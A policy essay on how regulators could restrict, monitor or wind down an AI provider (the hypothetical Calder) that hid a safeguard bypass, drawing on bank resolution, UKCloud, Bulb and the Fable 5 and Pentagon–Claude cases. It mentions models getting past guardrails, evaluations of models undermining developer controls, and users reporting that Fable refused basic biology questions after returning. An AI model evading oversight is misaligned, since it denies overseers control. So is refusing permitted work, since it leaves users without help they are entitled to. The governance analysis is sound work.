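The European Commission could already order the freeze on new customers, and the draft SAFE AI Act would let the US government limit how fast capabilities grow.

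An order for Calder might run as follows, with invented time limits:

- From the first day, Calder takes no new customers, and existing ones may not put the model to new critical uses. It may not raise prices or release a more capable model.
- Within five days, it switches off functions that could help an attacker, and closes any account whose owner it cannot identify.
- Within 21 days, it blocks the bypass, and independent testers complete the missing tests and try the bypass again.
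- For every month after that in which the testers are not satisfied, the ceiling on total use falls by 10% of its original level. Customers who can switch easily leave first.

The price freeze matters because the hospitals need three months to switch providers. Without the freeze, Calder could make up for lost growth by charging them more, and the sanction would harm the people the regulator wanted to protect.

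### Making the running service safer

A cap on growth does not stop an attacker who already has an account. The second item in the order addresses that danger, but it works only if Calder can separate the dangerous function from the essential ones.

Calder could probably keep operating safely under restrictions, because none of the hospitals, banks or public offices it serves needs help breaking into a computer system. If Calder serves only known institutions and limits each one to the task it pays for, an attacker would have to get in through a hospital's or a bank's account. The hackers who forged Microsoft credentials showed that this is possible, but it is much harder than opening an account under a false name.

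Calder should make these changes outside the model where it can. If it only instructs the model to refuse questions about hacking, the bypass may defeat that instruction as it defeated the original safeguards. An attacker can do far less with an account that accepts only scans and returns only a level of urgency.

This would not help if the fault lay in the essential function. If the model put urgent scans at the bottom of the list, Calder could not switch off the faulty function and keep the service. Radiologists would then need to check the order, and if the hospitals had too few of them, restrictions would offer no safe way to continue. Restricting accounts also gives little protection against a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, because the danger would not depend on who was using the model.

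### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

A regulator cannot safely lift restrictions unless someone can tell it whether the repairs worked. Tests of a finished model may not be enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which assesses AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

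Two AI developers have begun to give outsiders internal access. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic said it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold its shares. It can require METR to remove some sensitive information but cannot veto the conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

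On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

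OpenAI seems to be giving narrower access than it first promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge, but welcomes the pilot because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

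Redactions can leave readers unable to check a monitor's reasoning. METR shared its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep information from other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. A regulator overseeing Calder would need the full version, even if the public received a redacted one.

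### Whom the monitor answers to

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company employees.

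These ties don't prove that METR has softened its findings. It has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models might have crossed an early-warning threshold. The objection about authority is more serious. A bank supervisor can report a problem to an agency with power to restrict the bank, while METR can publish what it found and hope that Anthropic, its customers or the government will respond.

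Anthropic and OpenAI have signed a White House accord promising to work with outside evaluators, but the promise is voluntary. The companies that invite monitors may be those with the least to hide. Calder, which told nobody about the bypass, probably would not have volunteered.

A legal order could fix part of this. Calder would pay the regulator, and the regulator would choose the monitor, set the fee and receive the reports. Calder could object to the disclosure of a trade secret, but it could not end the contract or narrow the investigation. The regulator would replace the monitor's staff after a fixed period and bar them from working at Calder for some time afterwards. But a small agency might still accept whatever its monitor reported because it had nobody able to check the work. The agency could guard against this at little expense by having a separate team try the bypass again.

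### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has also restricted its own development twice. According to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, August 2026), it announced on 18 August 2026 a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

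Both pauses applied to development and left the models that customers were already using in service. A regulator could therefore order such a pause with little risk of disrupting hospitals. The pause would put pressure on the company by delaying it relative to its rivals, and would prevent further accidents in training. But it would not fix a flaw in a released model such as Calder's.

OpenAI's pauses show that a large developer can stop some of its most important work at short notice and start again. They are weaker evidence about compulsory pauses, because OpenAI chose when to stop and decided when it was safe to resume. A company might resist a pause that lasted until someone else judged it safe to resume.

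### When the restrictions do not end

The main danger of this approach is that temporary restrictions become permanent leniency. After a year without a disaster, the regulator may stop asking about the missing repair, and a company with enough loyal customers may decide to accept a cap indefinitely. Wells Fargo's assets were capped for more than seven years. The harm there was largely financial, so authorities could order compensation for some of it, but they could not compensate every victim of an attack that Calder's model had made possible.

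The falling ceiling in Calder's order is meant to prevent this. If Calder never satisfied the testers, the ceiling would reach zero ten months after the 21-day deadline. The benefits offices would have time to switch providers, which takes them six months. But the regulator has to be willing to let the ceiling fall, and it may hesitate if it doubts that the hospitals will have another provider to use.

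Ofwat lacked a credible threat of this kind. Britain has special administration, an insolvency procedure in which the administrator's first duty is to keep an essential service running. In principle, the law also allows it for serious performance failures, but the EFRA Committee found the rules so vague that using the procedure on those grounds alone would risk a legal battle. A water company that keeps polluting but can pay its debts may therefore stay under oversight for years. Calder is profitable, so a regulator with similar powers would have the same difficulty.

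## The case for a supervised wind-down

The regulator would find it easier to let Calder's ceiling fall if it knew how the hospitals and benefits offices would manage afterwards. A supervised wind-down, in which an official withdraws the model in stages, is meant to settle that in advance. Calder still loses its market, but without suddenly cutting off the people who depend on it. Bank authorities have worked out much of the method, and British governments have tried versions of it on a cloud company and an energy supplier.

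### How a bank closes while people still get paid

Suppose a bank handles wage payments for thousands of employers and also has a trading business with large losses. Under the Financial Stability Board's standard for resolution, the authority can move the payments business to a bridge bank and leave the trading business behind to sell or close later. The authority picks the bridge bank's managers and arranges its funding. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the FDIC moved its deposits to a bridge bank and sold most of the business to a competitor, First Citizens, two weeks later.

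Insurers are a closer parallel to Calder. An authority can stop a failed insurer from selling new policies while the insurer keeps paying claims on existing ones, an arrangement called run-off. The business shrinks as the policies expire, and policyholders don't have to find a new insurer in a hurry.

An authority has to plan all of this in advance. A bank's resolution plan, or living will, lists its critical functions, sets out how the authority would preserve or close each one, and identifies possible obstacles. The bank supplies the information, and the authorities make sure the plan is updated at least once a year. If they conclude that the plan would fail, they can order changes to the bank while it is still healthy, such as moving a critical service into a separate company.

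A bridge bank can also fail because it loses access to systems it doesn't own. Its payments business may run on software that the trading arm licenses and computers that a third company owns. The FSB's *Guidance on Arrangements to Support Operational Continuity in Resolution* (2024) therefore asks banks to record who owns and supplies what, keep enough money to pay for shared services throughout a resolution, and plan how to retain critical staff. Authorities may have little or no power over suppliers outside the bank's group, but the FSB thinks the risk of disruption may be low if a supplier is confident of payment.

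AI developers have done much less of this planning. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what happens when prevention fails. The paper proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in advance. Each plan would state what would trigger a response, what the organisation would do and what resources it would commit. Developers might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act.

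Mengesha suggests that a good plan could earn a developer regulatory forbearance, but that reward seems misplaced. A provider with a good plan is the one a regulator can close with the least disruption, so forgiving its breaches would leave the plan unused. Mengesha also suggests making good plans a condition for public contracts, which would encourage planning without weakening enforcement.

### Calder's first day under an administrator

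Suppose the regulator has used its five days, the missing tests show that the model gives real help to attackers, the bypass still works, and Calder's engineers can't say when they will fix it.

The regulator first needs a legal trigger. Banking law won't provide one because Calder is solvent. The UK government's *Bulb Energy Limited* explains that the British regime for energy companies also covers large suppliers that become insolvent. An AI law could set three conditions: the provider has committed a serious breach; it has missed its deadline for repairs, or nobody can show that the danger is limited; and a sudden withdrawal would interrupt a critical function. If the third condition isn't met, the regulator can order a recall. A provider that reaches the top step of an automatic ladder could meet the first two.

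The regulator then asks a court to appoint an administrator, who takes over from Calder's directors. The administrator's team needs someone who understands insolvency and someone who can secure an AI model, and neither should own shares in Calder or its rivals. The law must also rank the administrator's duties, and preventing misuse should come first, maintaining essential services second, and the interests of owners and creditors third. An ordinary liquidator tries to get the best price for a company's assets, which could mean selling a dangerous model to the highest bidder.

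Calder's owners would have a stronger claim to compensation than the owners of a failed bank. The Financial Stability Board wants creditors to receive at least what an ordinary liquidation would have paid them, and wants courts to award compensation instead of reversing an authority's decisions. Shareholders of an insolvent bank would have received little or nothing in a liquidation. Calder's shares are worth something, so the administrator should return any leftover money to the owners. They could sue for more, but they could not halt the wind-down in the meantime.

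On the first day the administrator also lists the critical functions: sorting scans, screening payments and drafting benefit decisions. The administrator closes every account that doesn't serve one of these functions and limits each remaining account to the task its institution pays for. The banks get six weeks to leave the provider, the hospitals get three months and the benefits offices get six months.

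### Engineers, chips and model weights

Rivals would try to hire Calder's engineers as soon as the news broke, and nobody could order the engineers to stay. Keeping an unchanged model online takes fewer people than developing a new one, so the administrator could concentrate on keeping the few who run and secure it. Those employees might receive a large bonus on the day the last benefits office stops using the model. When Octopus Energy took over Bulb, a failed competitor, it offered every employee a job and 94% stayed, according to Octopus Energy's *UK Government reaps £1.5bn profit from Octopus-Bulb deal, closing the bailout chapter* (2024). Calder's staff would have less reason to stay, because their jobs would end when the wind-down did.

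The people who hid the bypass may also understand it best. The administrator can keep paying them to answer questions but should take away their access to the running model.

Calder rents its computing power, and the data centre's owner may have the right to cancel the contract when an administrator is appointed. Bank authorities can suspend some cancellation rights, but the Financial Stability Board's example of a time limit is two business days, far too short for hospitals that need three months. The Board also wants banks' supply contracts to stay in force during a resolution and to be transferable to a new owner. Calder would need to negotiate the same terms before it got into trouble.

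Even a good contract may not keep the service running if the data centre belongs to a separate company with its own lenders. Wee's article in the Internet Policy Review describes a campus in Louisiana that Meta has agreed to lease, for which a separate company issued $27.3 billion in debt. The terms set out how investors recover their money if the leases end, but not whether a service that relies on the campus could continue. The administrator can probably keep Calder's service running by paying the bills if the landlord is solvent, but if the landlord defaults, its lenders might close or sell the building even though Calder has paid. The administrator has no authority over those lenders, so the living will should include spare computing capacity at another site, which Calder has already tested.

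Calder's most valuable and dangerous asset is its model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training that determine its answers. Anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without Calder's safeguards. On the first day, the administrator should change the passwords and cryptographic keys, including the keys that approve software updates. An independent custodian could hold part of the key that unlocks the weights, so that neither the custodian nor the administrator could copy them alone.

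### Moving the users and closing the model

The quickest fallback is Calder's previous version. If it passes the missing tests and resists the bypass, the hospitals could switch back to it long before they were ready for another company's model. In June 2026, Anthropic's older models stayed available while the two newest were suspended. But Calder's previous version might share the flaw, and a hospital would still have to check that it sorts scans correctly. A small model that can only sort scans would be safer, if one exists and the hospitals can validate it in time.

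Customers should choose their own replacements. The administrator should supply records and technical help, and keep the old service running alongside the new one for a period. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud providers to help customers switch. Exporting a customer's data may not preserve what a proprietary model did with it, according to the Internet Policy Review article, so the hospitals have to test the replacement on their own scans.

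When the last benefits office has left, the administrator switches the model off, cancels the keys and destroys the working copies. One sealed copy should go to a court or a public laboratory for a fixed period. Victims of an attack may need it to prove what the model did. The Microsoft investigation showed how little anyone can establish when a company hasn't kept the evidence.

Most of these steps need powers that AI regulators lack, as the table shows for the EU.

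| Power | Who would hold it | Position under the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start a staged withdrawal | The regulator, with a court's approval | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, and can make a staged plan binding if Calder offers one |
| Replace the managers | A court-appointed administrator | No such power |
| List the critical functions | The regulator, with health, banking and benefits authorities | The Commission can demand information from Calder, but has no duty to compile a list |
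| Pay for the service | The finance ministry, which then recovers the money | No fund |
| Stop suppliers from cancelling | The court | No such power |
| Hold the weights and keys | The administrator and an independent custodian | No express power |
| Approve a fallback model | The regulator | The Commission can evaluate models and order Calder to reduce risks |
| Make engineers stay | Nobody | No such power |

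If Calder were American, a European authority could perhaps take over a local subsidiary, but the weights and the engineers might be in California. The FSB warns that foreign courts and officials may not help an authority enforce service contracts. Bank authorities prepare for this by agreeing how the bank's home country and other countries will cooperate.

### UKCloud's last four months

UKCloud is the nearest precedent, because public bodies depended on its computers and the company closed for good. Its directors asked the court to wind it up, according to *UKCloud Limited and Virtual Infrastructure Group Limited*, by the accounting firm EY. On 25 October 2022 the court put the company under the Official Receiver, a government official who handles liquidations, and managers from EY helped him run it.

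The government provided £20 million in working capital and promised to cover the Official Receiver's costs and any legal claims against him. The minister responsible said that an ordinary liquidation could not have protected public services in this way (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2022).

The money did not cover everything. Trendall (2022) reported in *Cabinet Office warned of ‘serious risk’ to services* that about a week into November the liquidators raised prices roughly sevenfold, backdated to the start of the month. A customer that had been paying £50,000 a month now owed about £350,000. The liquidators could not legally run the company at a loss, and customers who didn't pay had no guarantee that their critical services would continue. A small company that supplied software to the NHS had earlier estimated that moving would take three months.

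By 22 February 2023 UKCloud's services had ceased and its former customers had moved to other suppliers, according to the UK government's *Virtual Infrastructure Group Limited and UKCloud Limited*. Quin (2023) told Parliament in *Contingent Liabilities* that the government had kept public services going. The cost was also lower than the first estimate of up to £40 million, according to the Cabinet Office (2024), which told a parliamentary committee that by April 2024 it had recovered £2.5 million of its £20 million and knew of no claims on its guarantee.

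But UKCloud's customers had a head start. When the company collapsed, the government said most departments had already moved. A year earlier, Computer Weekly had reported that the Cabinet Office was telling departments not to use UKCloud, though officials disputed the report at the time, according to The Stack. Calder's customers would learn of the order on the day it took effect. UKCloud was also not dangerous to operate, so an extra month of service cost money but did not expose anyone to attack.

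The American data-centre company Cyxtera kept operating during its insolvency without public money. It entered court-supervised restructuring in June 2023, and some of its lenders committed up to $200 million to fund operations, subject to court approval. The Internet Policy Review article notes that Cyxtera reported uninterrupted service. Private lenders will fund an insolvent company's operations if they expect to own or sell a working business afterwards, but they would not have that reason to fund the last six months of a model that the regulator intends to shut down.

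### Bulb's thirteen months in special administration

British law gives a failed energy supplier's customers more protection than UKCloud's customers had. When a small supplier fails, the regulator Ofgem normally moves its customers to another company. Bulb was too big for that to be the best option. It had 1.5 million customers when it became insolvent in November 2021, during a surge in energy prices that helped bring down 29 suppliers in under a year.

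According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023), Ofgem applied to the High Court with a minister's consent, and the court appointed three administrators from the advisory firm Teneo. They ran Bulb day to day, and the government agreed that month to provide up to £1.7 billion. Supplies continued, and the charity Citizens Advice said that nobody had reported a significant change in service.

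Finding a buyer for Bulb took ten months. Advisers on the sale contacted 77 companies and investors and received one final bid, from Octopus. Three other suppliers challenged the deal in court and lost, according to Mills & Reeve's *Court upholds sale of Bulb to Octopus Energy*. Bulb's customers moved to a new company owned by Octopus in December 2022, 13 months after the administration began. The administrators still had creditors to pay in April 2025, as The Gazette's *Notice of Intended Dividends* (2025) shows.

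By January 2023 the administrators expected the government to spend £3.02 billion, about £2,000 per customer. The official forecast in November 2022 had been £6.49 billion, but energy prices then fell. Octopus made its final repayment in September 2024, bringing its total repayments to more than £3 billion, and described the result as a £1.5 billion profit for the government. That profit figure seems to leave out the cost of running the administration. City A.M.'s *Octopus to repay £3bn of Bulb nationalisation costs after supplier’s collapse* reported that the government expected its gains to cover all but £6 million of that cost.

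The government told Teneo to buy energy at each day's price, although Ofgem recommended fixing at least some prices in advance. Teneo estimated that this saved taxpayers £240.7 million, but it could have cost them a great deal if prices had risen. Calder's administrator might face similar pressure from its funder. To limit its bill, a finance ministry could press for the hospitals to leave after six weeks, before they had finished testing a replacement.

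### The continuity-funding gap

The Internet Policy Review article uses the term "continuity-funding gap" for the difference between what it costs to maintain, transfer or safely shut down a service and what someone can legally spend on it in time. Even a profitable provider can have such a gap, because its income falls faster than its costs during a wind-down.

Suppose Calder earns €6 million a month from its customers after computing costs: €2 million from banks, €1 million from hospitals, €1 million from public offices and €2 million from everyone else. Engineers, security and the minimum charge for its data centre cost €5 million a month, however many customers remain. Calder therefore makes a profit of €1 million a month until the administrator closes the ordinary accounts.

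| Month | Customers still connected | Their contribution (€ million) | Fixed costs (€ million) | Shortfall (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Banks, hospitals, public offices | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | Hospitals, public offices, and banks for half the month | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | Hospitals, public offices | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 to 6 | Public offices | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| Total | | 12 | 30 | 18 |

There is no funding gap if Calder has €20 million in the bank and the administrator can spend it, but the gap is €18 million if a lender can seize the account first, as Builder.ai's lender did. The first month needs only €1 million, but a grant that takes three weeks to approve will arrive too late for banks that can bear only an hour's interruption.

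Two-thirds of the shortfall comes from the last three months, when Calder serves only the public offices. To cover the costs themselves, the offices would have to pay five times as much as before, nearly as large an increase as UKCloud's customers faced. Spending €6 million on temporary caseworkers would be cheaper if it let the offices leave three months early.

Someone has to provide the rest of the funding. The Financial Stability Board accepts temporary public funding for banks, but wants the authorities to recover any losses from shareholders and unsecured creditors, and then from the industry if necessary. In Bulb's case, the law allowed the government to recover a shortfall through a charge on energy suppliers, who would have passed it on to their customers.

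For AI, each large provider that serves critical users could post a bond equal to its own estimated gap. An industry-wide fund would make the rival that ran all its tests help pay for Calder's breach. With individual bonds, Calder could reduce its own by helping its customers prepare to leave. But €18 million is a lot of money for a small company, so the requirement might keep new providers from serving hospitals, which would then depend on fewer suppliers. A provider could reduce that burden by serving critical users only where they have a working fallback.

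### Selling the customers without the model

A bridge bank works because an authority can separate a bank's sound business from its bad loans, but Calder's useful service and its dangerous ability come from the same weights. If the administrator sells the weights to a competitor or moves them to a bridge company, the dangerous ability goes with them, and a buyer with weaker security could increase the risk.

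The administrator should therefore sell the customer contracts and keep the weights. Octopus did something similar with Bulb, taking up to six months to move the customers onto its own systems. But electricity is the same whoever sells it, while another company's model might rank the same scans differently. That would make the contracts worth less to a buyer, and the sale might not cover much of the cost of the wind-down.

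The flawed model stays in service until its users have moved, so a wind-down has the same weakness as continued operation under restrictions. If the model might act harmfully without being told to, or sorts scans incorrectly, the regulator may have to disconnect the users on the first day and spend the money on radiologists instead.

### Why Switzerland left its plan unused

Officials may also refuse to use a wind-down plan. In March 2023, customers were rapidly withdrawing money from Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for the bank but feared that using it would spread the panic to other banks. They instead spent a weekend arranging for UBS, a larger rival, to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs, with a government guarantee against some of the losses. An emergency decree let the deal proceed without a shareholder vote. International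 regulators later concluded that the resolution plan had been a workable alternative.

If regulators shrank from using a plan that had taken years to prepare, an AI regulator might well abandon a newer one. A merger would tempt it for good reasons, since a larger company could keep Calder's engineers and pay its bills, and the hospitals would not have to wait for court approval. But the buyer would become harder to replace, as UBS did, and might keep the flawed model running because it had just bought it. The regulator could accept the merger on condition that the new owner withdrew the model by the dates in the original plan, and could require a bond in case the owner missed those dates.

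Officials are probably more willing to use a procedure they have used before. The British government funded and indemnified the Official Receiver again in August 2025, when a steelmaker went into liquidation, though it told Parliament that it could not yet say how much money he would need. An AI regulator could practise before an emergency by winding down an outdated model that a few hospitals still used.

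### Whether to close the model or the company

The regulator should wind down whichever part of the business is causing the danger. Calder's bypass is a fault in one version of one model. If the previous version is safe, withdrawing the current one deals with it, costs far less than closing the company and keeps the engineers in their jobs.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) gives reasons to look beyond the model. An AI product often combines several models with other software, and its abilities depend partly on the computing power available to it. Withdrawing one model might therefore leave a similar danger in the product. Other risks, such as an employee sabotaging a company's safety systems, don't depend on any model's properties.

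Calder's staff also hid the flaw, and a new model would not fix that. If the same managers stay, they may hide the next flaw. A regulator can remove managers without closing the company, if the law allows it. The administrator could run Calder for a few months, dismiss those responsible, and return control to the owners once outside testers had approved both the model and the company's reporting.

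For a company with many products, the administrator's authority could cover only the model in question and the staff, contracts and computers that support it. Alphabet's advertising business, for example, would carry on. Limiting the administrator's authority in this way is easier if the company has already put the critical service into a separate subsidiary, as authorities can require banks to do. Otherwise the administrator would have to argue with the rest of the company over shared engineers and data centres.

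Closing a company makes sense when its managers have repeatedly deceived the regulator, or when none of its models can pass the tests and nobody credible wants to run the business. Calder has one product, so closing the company would follow if both the current and previous versions failed the tests.

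## How hard is it to do without a provider?

The choice between the four answers depends heavily on how much time Calder's customers need to leave. In the invented example, that ranges from six weeks for the banks to six months for the benefits offices. If every hospital could move in a week, the regulator could recall the model with little harm. But if they needed three years, Calder could ignore a falling ceiling or a wind-down plan, because nobody would carry either out.

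People have lost AI services in several ways since 2023, with very different amounts of warning.

| What users lost | Warning | Duration | What they could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Less than a day | About four weeks | Tools that get round a national block |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | None for customers | 18 days until the government lifted its controls | Anthropic's older models, or a rival's |
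| Claude at the Pentagon, from February 2026 | Six months | No return planned | Other companies' models, after security approval |
| ChatGPT during outages | None | Usually hours | Rival chatbots |

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, it received the export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It disabled both models for everyone that day, and its customers had no warning. Anthropic itself may have had some informal warning. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

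The government cited national security because officials feared that hostile users could bypass the models' guardrails. Anthropic said the letter contained no specifics and that officials had described the bypass only verbally. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a bypass.

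Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that applying the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to selected users, which Bove counts as more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the decision rested on Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the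 controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

Evidence of harm to users is thin. Anthropic apologised for the disruption, and some European lawmakers complained of an American "kill switch", but nobody appears to have measured how much work users lost during the 18 days. The complaints in *Fable's Return and Fallout* are about the model after its return. Anthropic had added guardrails that sent some cybersecurity questions to the weaker Opus 4.8, and users reported that Fable now refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. The company said it would try to distinguish misuse from legitimate requests more accurately. A hospital that had validated Fable 5 in early June would have had to check the changed model again in July.

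Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud regained access slightly later than those who bought it directly from Anthropic. A bank with contracts at all three clouds would still have lost access to the model.

Few customers could have come to depend on a model in three days, and anyone who had been using Opus 4.8 on 8 June could go back to it on the 12th. The suspension is therefore poor evidence of how hard it would be to do without a model like Calder's, which hospitals have used for months. It does suggest that withdrawing a version is least disruptive soon after its release, before customers have rebuilt their work around it and while its predecessor is still running. A regulator could extend that period by requiring providers to keep the previous version available for six months after each release.

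### Getting Claude out of the Pentagon

The American military had relied on Claude for much longer. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had not broken any safety obligation, so the case is useful only as evidence of how long a large organisation needs to replace a model.

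At the end of February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk in early March. Air Force Times (2026) dates the designation to 3 March, while Fortune (2026) reported a Pentagon statement of 5 March that it took effect immediately. The six months ran out in late August or early September, depending on which announcement they are counted from.

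*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, in Scientific American, cites a source close to the defence-software company Palantir as saying that installing another model is the quick part. But the Pentagon had no substitute ready. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the security requirements for classified networks, and until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on them. Any replacement had to pass the same reviews. Technicians also had to disconnect Claude from the software built around it, one piece at a time. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months".

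Kahn also worried about the staff who would use the replacement. After months of working with Claude, they had learned where it tended to go wrong, and they might keep checking for its mistakes while the new model made different ones.

Many users did not want to switch from Claude. One contractor told Air Force Times that career IT staff hated the order because they had finally got people comfortable with AI. Some users delayed the switch, and others prepared to go back to Claude in case the two sides settled.

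In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* reports that the military used Claude to summarise reports, organise logistics data and find supply gaps. Officials kept using the model in a war after calling the company a national-security risk, apparently because they had no replacement ready. The Defense Department could not carry out its own ban at once, and a hospital with one IT manager is unlikely to switch any faster.

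The Pentagon narrowly missed its deadline. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, said about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports his claim that Palantir's Maven system, which military staff use to plan operations, had switched months earlier. On 11 October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that he named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as substitutes, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

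Both men had an interest in making the change sound easy, because Michael ran the migration and Sankar credits Palantir's commercial growth to customers' ability to switch models. Their accounts are the best evidence that use has ended, but much weaker evidence that the move did no harm.

Opinions of the replacements differ. The contractor who spoke to Air Force Times in March thought Claude was the best model and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers. In September, Michael said that Maven users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Both accounts may be right, since the alternatives had six months to improve. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the government platform's restrictions, which ruled out agents and inbox access,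 so the comparison does not show how changing suppliers affected productivity.

The Pentagon had advantages that Calder's customers would lack: six months' notice, enormous buying power and rival providers eager for its business, one of which announced a deal within hours of the blacklisting. But it was unusually slow to approve software, and replacing a model that people had built into their work still took it at least six months. The three to six months assumed for Calder's hospitals and benefits offices therefore looks plausible, or a little optimistic. Whatever the merits of the dispute, Michael himself called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake.

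### Two rulings on the same blacklisting

Two courts reached opposite conclusions about the designation. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, permanently blocked it. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes a CNN report that she called it "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's speech and found that the company had not received a fair process beforehand. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling only stopped the government from turning a contract dispute into a campaign against the company, for example by telling contractors to end unrelated business with it.

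On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Both rulings can stand for now because the Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and it is considering an appeal to the full court.

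The majority in Washington was also concerned about dependence. It took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Customers share the regulator's problem, since a user who cannot replace a model is subject to its provider's decisions as well as the government's.

Neither court ordered the Pentagon to keep Claude, so the rulings did not decide whether the migration went ahead. But litigation can slow a migration, because users who expect a court to reverse an order have a reason to delay leaving, as some military users did in March. If Calder appealed, a hospital might wait for the judgment before paying to validate another model. An order for a staged withdrawal should therefore state that its dates apply during any appeal unless a judge suspends them.

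### What researchers have measured

*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the June order the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model, which is true only if a ban in one country does not count. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks.

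In their first paper on Italy's ChatGPT ban, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries, using records of more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting round the block, so some of the recovery may have come from people who had regained access.

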